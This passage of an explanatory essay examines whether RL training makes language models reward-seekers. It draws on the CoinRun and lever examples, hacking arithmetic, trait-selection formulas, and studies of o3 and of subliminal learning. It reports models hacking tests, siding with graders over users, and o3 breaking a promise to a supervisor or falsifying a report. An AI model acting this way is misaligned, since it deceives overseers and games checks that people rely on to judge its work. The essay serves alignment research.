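An experiment by Langosco and others illustrates the fourth step. They trained an agent in the video game CoinRun, with the coin always at the right end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran to the right. Going to the coin and going right had always earned the same reward, so training had favoured both. Turner makes a similar point about evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes without making that their main aim.

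Turner also argues that an agent might resist becoming a reward-seeker. An agent that cares about tidying up could foresee that pressing its own reward button would train it to press the button instead of tidying, and so leave the button alone. This argument is the most speculative part of the case because it depends on the agent already having stable goals and understanding its own training.

The first step is correct for REINFORCE and related algorithms, and it is close to how the data-generation view describes RL. But the argument shows only that reward-seeking isn't guaranteed. How likely reward-seeking is depends on the third step, and therefore on what the model is already doing when RL begins.

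Pretraining text often discusses RL, benchmarks and test suites, so some of a language model's early attempts may well include reasoning about the grader, such as "the tests probably check this case". If those attempts score well, the update strengthens that reasoning along with everything else in them. Ringer wrote that a learned goal would obviously be something other than reward because the model never sees the reward, but that doesn't follow if the model has read about rewards. Turner conceded in 2025 that the original essay had overlooked this, and now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did before.

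Turner still doesn't expect ordinary RL to produce a model whose main aim is reward, and has proposed a strict test for one. Given a clear choice between a higher reward and finishing the task, the model would have to choose the reward more than 70% of the time, across varied tasks. It would also have to interfere with the reward process itself. Writing expected answers into a program wouldn't count, because that is an unintended way of completing the task. Turner cites an Anthropic experiment in which Claude almost never rewrote its own reward function, although it could.

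### Can selection produce a model that pursues reward?

A critic can accept that reward only weights attempts and still expect training to produce models that seek reward. How an update works doesn't settle what kind of model it will produce. Next-token prediction is a simple objective, but training on it has produced models that can write working programs. Evolution also works only by selection, and it produced people who can decide to win a game of Go and plan how to do it.

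Gwern gives an example with two levers, of which only the left one pays out. A simple network without memory, trained with REINFORCE, learns to pull the left lever. If the developer then swaps the levers, the network keeps pulling the left one, as Turner's argument would suggest. But if the network also receives a record of its past payouts, and the developer swaps the levers from time to time during training, REINFORCE produces a network that pursues the payout. After a swap, this network pulls the wrong lever a few times and then switches to the other one, even if the developer has stopped updating it.

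Language models don't usually see their scores, but a coding agent sees test results and error messages, which are similar. The example also doesn't depend on a policy gradient. If the developer used RFT instead, repeatedly keeping the highest-reward runs and training on those, the network would learn the same behaviour, because runs in which it changed levers quickly would be over-represented.

Systems that search differ because they can use an estimate of the reward while choosing what to do. Gwern points out that game-playing programs like AlphaZero, when ahead, give up pieces or territory to make the win safer, since the reward depends on winning, not on the margin. Turner replies that the network guiding the search has learned to value things that were correlated with winning in the past, which isn't the same as valuing the reward signal.

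Part of this disagreement is about words. In best-of-n sampling, the whole system searches for text with a high reward, although the model inside it hasn't changed. Whether this counts as "optimising reward" depends on whether the question is about the system or the model.

Another reply is that online learning is to blame, not RL as such. In one case of reward hacking, an agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners went round in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. On this account, an offline method would be less likely to learn that behaviour, because a fixed dataset contains little of it to reinforce.

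Some arithmetic supports this. Suppose a model hacks the tests in one attempt in 1,000, the hack always passes, and honest attempts pass 25% of the time. About 0.4% of the passing attempts are then hacks, so RFT on a single batch would leave hacking rare. If the developer draws new attempts after every round, and the model doesn't get better at honest work, the odds of a hack quadruple each time:

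| Rounds of RFT | Share of attempts that are hacks |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.4% |
| 2 | 1.6% |
| 3 | 6.0% |
| 4 | 20% |
| 5 | 51% |

Hacking would also compound under GRPO. In this example, its growth depends mostly on how many times the model samples and learns, not on whether the update is SFT or a policy gradient. This is a problem for anyone hoping to replace RL with something safer, because RFT came closest to GRPO in the controlled comparisons when its attempts were constantly refreshed. The growth slows as honest attempts pass more often. If they passed 90% of the time, the odds of a hack would rise by only 11% per round.

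### Which traits spread during RL?

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, tries to make such arguments quantitative. Its co-authors include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, describes the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that researchers can measure and compare them. A trait is any property that some attempts have and others lack, such as reasoning about the grader.

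*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a simple formula for the most basic pressure, inspired by population genetics. If a trait appears in a fraction $f$ of attempts, and those attempts have an average advantage of $\bar{A}$, then one batch of GRPO changes the trait's weight (on a logarithmic scale) by

$$\Delta w = c\, f\, \bar{A},$$

where $c$ is a constant that depends on the training recipe.

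In the eight attempts at the primes problem, the two correct ones have advantages of +1.73 and the other six have −0.58. If in two of these attempts the model wonders what the checker is looking for, and both are correct, that trait gains $0.25 \times 1.73c = 0.43c$. If one is correct and one is wrong, it gains $0.14c$, and if both are wrong, it loses $0.14c$. A trait that appears in four attempts, one of them correct, doesn't change, because one in four is also the success rate across all eight.

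Training strengthens rare traits much more slowly than common ones, which is one reason the starting model matters. A trait that appears in one attempt in 1,000 gains only 1/250 as much per batch as one that appears in a quarter of attempts, if both have the same average advantage of 1.73.

A trait can also spread without contributing to the reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (November 2026) demonstrates this with a toy policy that chooses from a fixed list of actions. The reward depends only on an action's quality, but the researchers also give actions a trait that is correlated with quality. GRPO made the trait more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. If no action had the trait, it stayed absent. The Price equation, from evolutionary biology, closely matched the changes.

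The makers of the Beam model report that how often a behaviour occurred after SFT was a useful guide to how often it occurred after RL, but that some behaviours changed dramatically. Including the advantage made the predictions more accurate. The makers used the same approach to predict gains in reward from the SFT model, and compared those predictions with the results of 318 training runs.

The frequency and the advantage in the formula are both properties of the scored attempts, so a developer could estimate from a batch of attempts which traits RL is about to spread. This supports the data-generation view. RFT should spread the same traits, because it trains on the correct attempts, and with pass/fail rewards a trait has a positive average advantage exactly when it is more common among correct attempts than among all attempts.

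But the formula covers only one batch on one kind of task, and both terms change as the model changes. It also leaves out how learning on one task affects behaviour on another, and this effect may favour reward-seeking.

### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Van der Weij and colleagues predict that, with the same amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as reward-seeking. Suppose a developer has enough compute for 100,000 attempts. If they all take place in one environment, the model can practise a trick that works only there in every attempt. If they are split evenly across 100 environments, the model can practise each local trick in at most 1,000 attempts, but it can still practise working out what the grader rewards in all 100,000.

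*Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, covers this in more detail. In each attempt at a task, the model being trained either reasons about reward or relies on task-specific skills. Both approaches can eventually reach a perfect score, and each improves faster the more the model uses it. In a single environment, reward-seeking takes over if it starts out more successful or improves quickly enough to catch up. With more environments, learning in one carries over to others, which helps reward-seeking most if reward-seeking transfers at least as well as task-specific skills.

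In the simulations, even a small initial tendency to seek reward could become dominant if the training was varied enough. The rarer the tendency was at the start, the more environments were needed for this to happen, and the relationship was close to a straight line on a log-log plot.

Some of the model's assumptions help produce this result. It assumes that getting better at a task without thinking about reward doesn't make the reward-seeking approach any better. The essay describes this as unrealistic, though dropping the assumption would probably help reward-seeking. The model also doesn't penalise the extra reasoning. A commenter objected that reward-seeking may depend on skill at the specific task, since knowing what the grader rewards is of little use to a model that can't do the task. Arithmetic also carries over between tasks without being a form of reward-seeking, so varied training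 should favour general skills as well.

If the prediction is right, the variety of tasks that makes a model more capable could also make it pay more attention to its grader, and using RFT on those tasks wouldn't prevent this.

### Did o3 become more of a reward-seeker?

The best evidence that RL increases reward-seeking comes from OpenAI's o3. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examined four versions of the model saved at different stages of one RL run. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training, so these aren't the versions OpenAI released.

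A reward-seeker and a model that does what its developer intends behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs about what the grader rewards and checked whether its behaviour changed to match. To change those beliefs, they fine-tuned the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and training manuals, written as though some claim were true. They did not use the simpler method of putting the claim in the prompt because the model might have recognised a test.

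In one version of the experiment, half the documents describe a grader that prefers one way of building lists in Python, and the other half describe users who prefer another. A second copy of the model learns the reverse. If $R$ is the rate at which a model writes code in style $f$, the researchers compare

$$R(\text{grader wants } f,\ \text{users don't}) - R(\text{users want } f,\ \text{grader doesn't}).$$

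A positive difference means that the model favors the grader's preferences over the users'. Most results are in log-odds, which makes differences comparable when a style is already very common or very rare. The grader and users must have conflicting preferences because, in early trials where the documents described only one group's preferences, models attributed those preferences to other people too.

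Researchers tested the method on three models that they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership, respectively. On short Python problems, the method identified the right target every time. On three other tests, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader, perhaps because its training hadn't fully worked.

With o3, the researchers trained 36 altered copies of each saved version and averaged the results over 14 coding tests. Later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did, whether the grader conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. This increase was clear on two of the four main tests and uncertain on the other two. The gaps in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little. Later versions are therefore unlikely to have simply been better at absorbing the documents, since that should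 have widened those gaps too.

The most striking result comes from a test of honesty in which the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, and then needed that tool to finish the task. The documents said either that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or that the grader rewarded honesty while the leadership wanted the task finished.

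| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader wanted task completion | Broke the promise when the grader wanted honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

The late version already broke its promise about as often before reading any documents, so the documents didn't teach it to lie. They made it stop when it believed that the grader valued honesty, even though the same documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task done. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed a similar pattern.

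The results make Turner's original scepticism harder to defend, but they don't meet Turner's strict test, since the model didn't tamper with its reward. They also don't show what the model ultimately wants, because Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it values approval for its own sake or uses it to protect some other goal. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* cautions against calling o3 simply a model that wants reward on the current task, because nobody can tell whether that description is right.

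Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* lists several motives that would look alike in training. One is to get a high reward for the whole attempt, another is to get a good outcome for each action, and a third is to be deployed, whatever reward that takes. When each attempt gets a single reward at the end, the first two motives lead to identical behaviour, so no amount of RL data of that kind could distinguish them.

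These experiments don't distinguish between the two views of RL either. They compare earlier and later versions of a model, and the later versions had gone through both more attempts and more updates.

### How far does reward hacking spread?

Training a model to reward-hack seems to make it more of a reward-seeker. Højmark and colleagues applied their method to models that Redwood Research had trained to reward-hack. On the list-building question, gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points before the hacking training and 86 after. Kimi K2.5 shifted by 2 points before and 15 after.

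But the change may be limited to situations that resemble graded tasks. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment by Qi and others at Anthropic, who trained a version of Claude on the most flawed RL environments they could find. The model cheated inventively on benchmarks but still refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. It would do such things if the prompt said that a grader was scoring it and the grader was clearly visible.

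SFT on bad examples can have much wider effects. In 2025 Owain Evans and others fine-tuned a model on insecure code, and it began recommending expired medicines and praising Hitler. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* stresses that this result came from SFT, not RL. In a later Anthropic study, MacDiarmid and others did find broad misbehaviour after reward hacking in real RL environments, but they had also trained the model on synthetic documents.

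The SFT and RL data differed too much to conclude that the two updates produce different motives, with SFT making a model bad in general and RL making it bad only when it expects a score. The SFT data was insecure code that the model wouldn't normally have written, whereas RL used the model's own attempts at tasks with an obvious grader. Attributing the difference to the update would require an experiment that runs SFT on the RL model's own hacks.

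What a model learns from a hack also depends partly on the instructions in the prompt. In the study by MacDiarmid and others, one remedy that worked was inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that the hack is acceptable. The model can then make the same hacks and earn the same rewards, but it learns less general misbehaviour from them. SFT data contains these instructions too.

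### Does filtering the data remove the problem?

Two experiments from 2025 suggest that discarding every bad attempt isn't enough to keep a model from learning bad motives. A developer might hope it would be if the reward only determines which attempts the model learns from.

Azarbal and others had a model attempt tasks under a prompt that encouraged reward hacking. They removed every attempt that hacked, then ran SFT on the honest ones without the encouraging prompt. The trained model hacked more often than before. They argue that the reasoning in those attempts still dwelt on hacking even though the final answers were honest, so the model learned to consider it.

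This is a problem for both RFT and RL, since a verifier that checks only the result would reward those attempts too. The set-up was artificial, because ordinary training doesn't generate attempts under one prompt and then train on them under another. But the experiment shows that SFT on attempts with perfectly accurate labels can make reward hacking more common, without any policy gradient.

A developer could respond by filtering the reasoning as well. Cloud and others found a limit to such filtering in their work on subliminal learning. They instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers, then discarded any sequence that didn't fit a strict format. When they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining sequences, the copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%.

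Another experiment used a teacher that had become misaligned through training on insecure code. Numbers with bad associations, such as 666, were removed from the data it generated. Its students still gave misaligned answers to almost 10% of open-ended questions, compared with under 1% for students of ordinary teachers. The effect largely disappeared when the student and the teacher came from different base models.

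Cloud and others also proved a result that helps explain this. In a simplified version, the teacher differs from the student's starting point by a small change in parameters, $\Delta_T$. Let $J$ be the matrix that converts small changes in parameters into changes in the model's outputs on the training prompts. The two models' outputs then differ by $J\Delta_T$, and one gradient step to reduce the squared difference changes the student by $\Delta_S = \eta J^\top J \Delta_T$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The two changes are related by

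$$\Delta_S \cdot \Delta_T = \eta\, \lVert J \Delta_T \rVert^2 \geq 0.$$

This can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the prompts are about. It usually moves at least slightly towards the teacher, even in traits unrelated to the training text. If the student and teacher have different base models, the student's $J$ no longer describes how the teacher's outputs came about, and the argument fails.

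DeepSeek and Tencent each retrained the original checkpoint on the RL-trained model's outputs, so teacher and student shared a base model. The student might therefore have inherited the motives that RL produced in the teacher, even though the companies discarded the RL weights. Nobody seems to have tested this on such a pipeline, and a large, mixed dataset may dilute the effect.

Filters also miss motives that leave no trace in the text. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's findings on Claude Opus 4.8, where a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled RL attempts, even though neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. A reward-seeker that correctly guesses what the grader rewards will also produce the attempts that the filter is designed to keep.

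### The missing comparison

The closest thing to a direct test comes from the o3 study, in which Højmark and colleagues built their grader-pleasing model entirely with SFT to check their method. They instructed gpt-oss-120b to act on the grader's behalf, kept the attempts that did so, rewrote the reasoning to omit the instruction, and trained on the result. The new model sided with the grader over users by 81 percentage points on one measure. SFT can therefore produce a strong reward-seeker if the examples already display the motive. In an RL run, nobody gives that instruction, so the motive has to spread from whatever the model does on its own.

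A proper test would start with an RL run in which hacking is possible and save every attempt. The researchers would then train three more copies of the starting model:

- one with RFT, drawing fresh attempts as often as the RL run did;
- one with SFT on the successful attempts saved from the whole run;
- one with SFT on successful attempts from the finished RL model.

Researchers would measure how often each copy hacks and how strongly it sides with the grader when its beliefs change. The strong form of the data-generation view predicts that the RFT copy will match the RL model on both measures. If the RL model sides with the grader much more than an RFT copy that hacks equally often, the update itself must have contributed to the difference.

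Comparing the two SFT copies would help show how a motive develops. In the arithmetic example, hacks make up half of all attempts by the end but average only about 13% over the six batches. A copy trained on the whole run should therefore hack less than one trained on the finished model's output. If both were equally motivated to satisfy the grader, the motive would have to depend on something other than how often hacks appear in the data.
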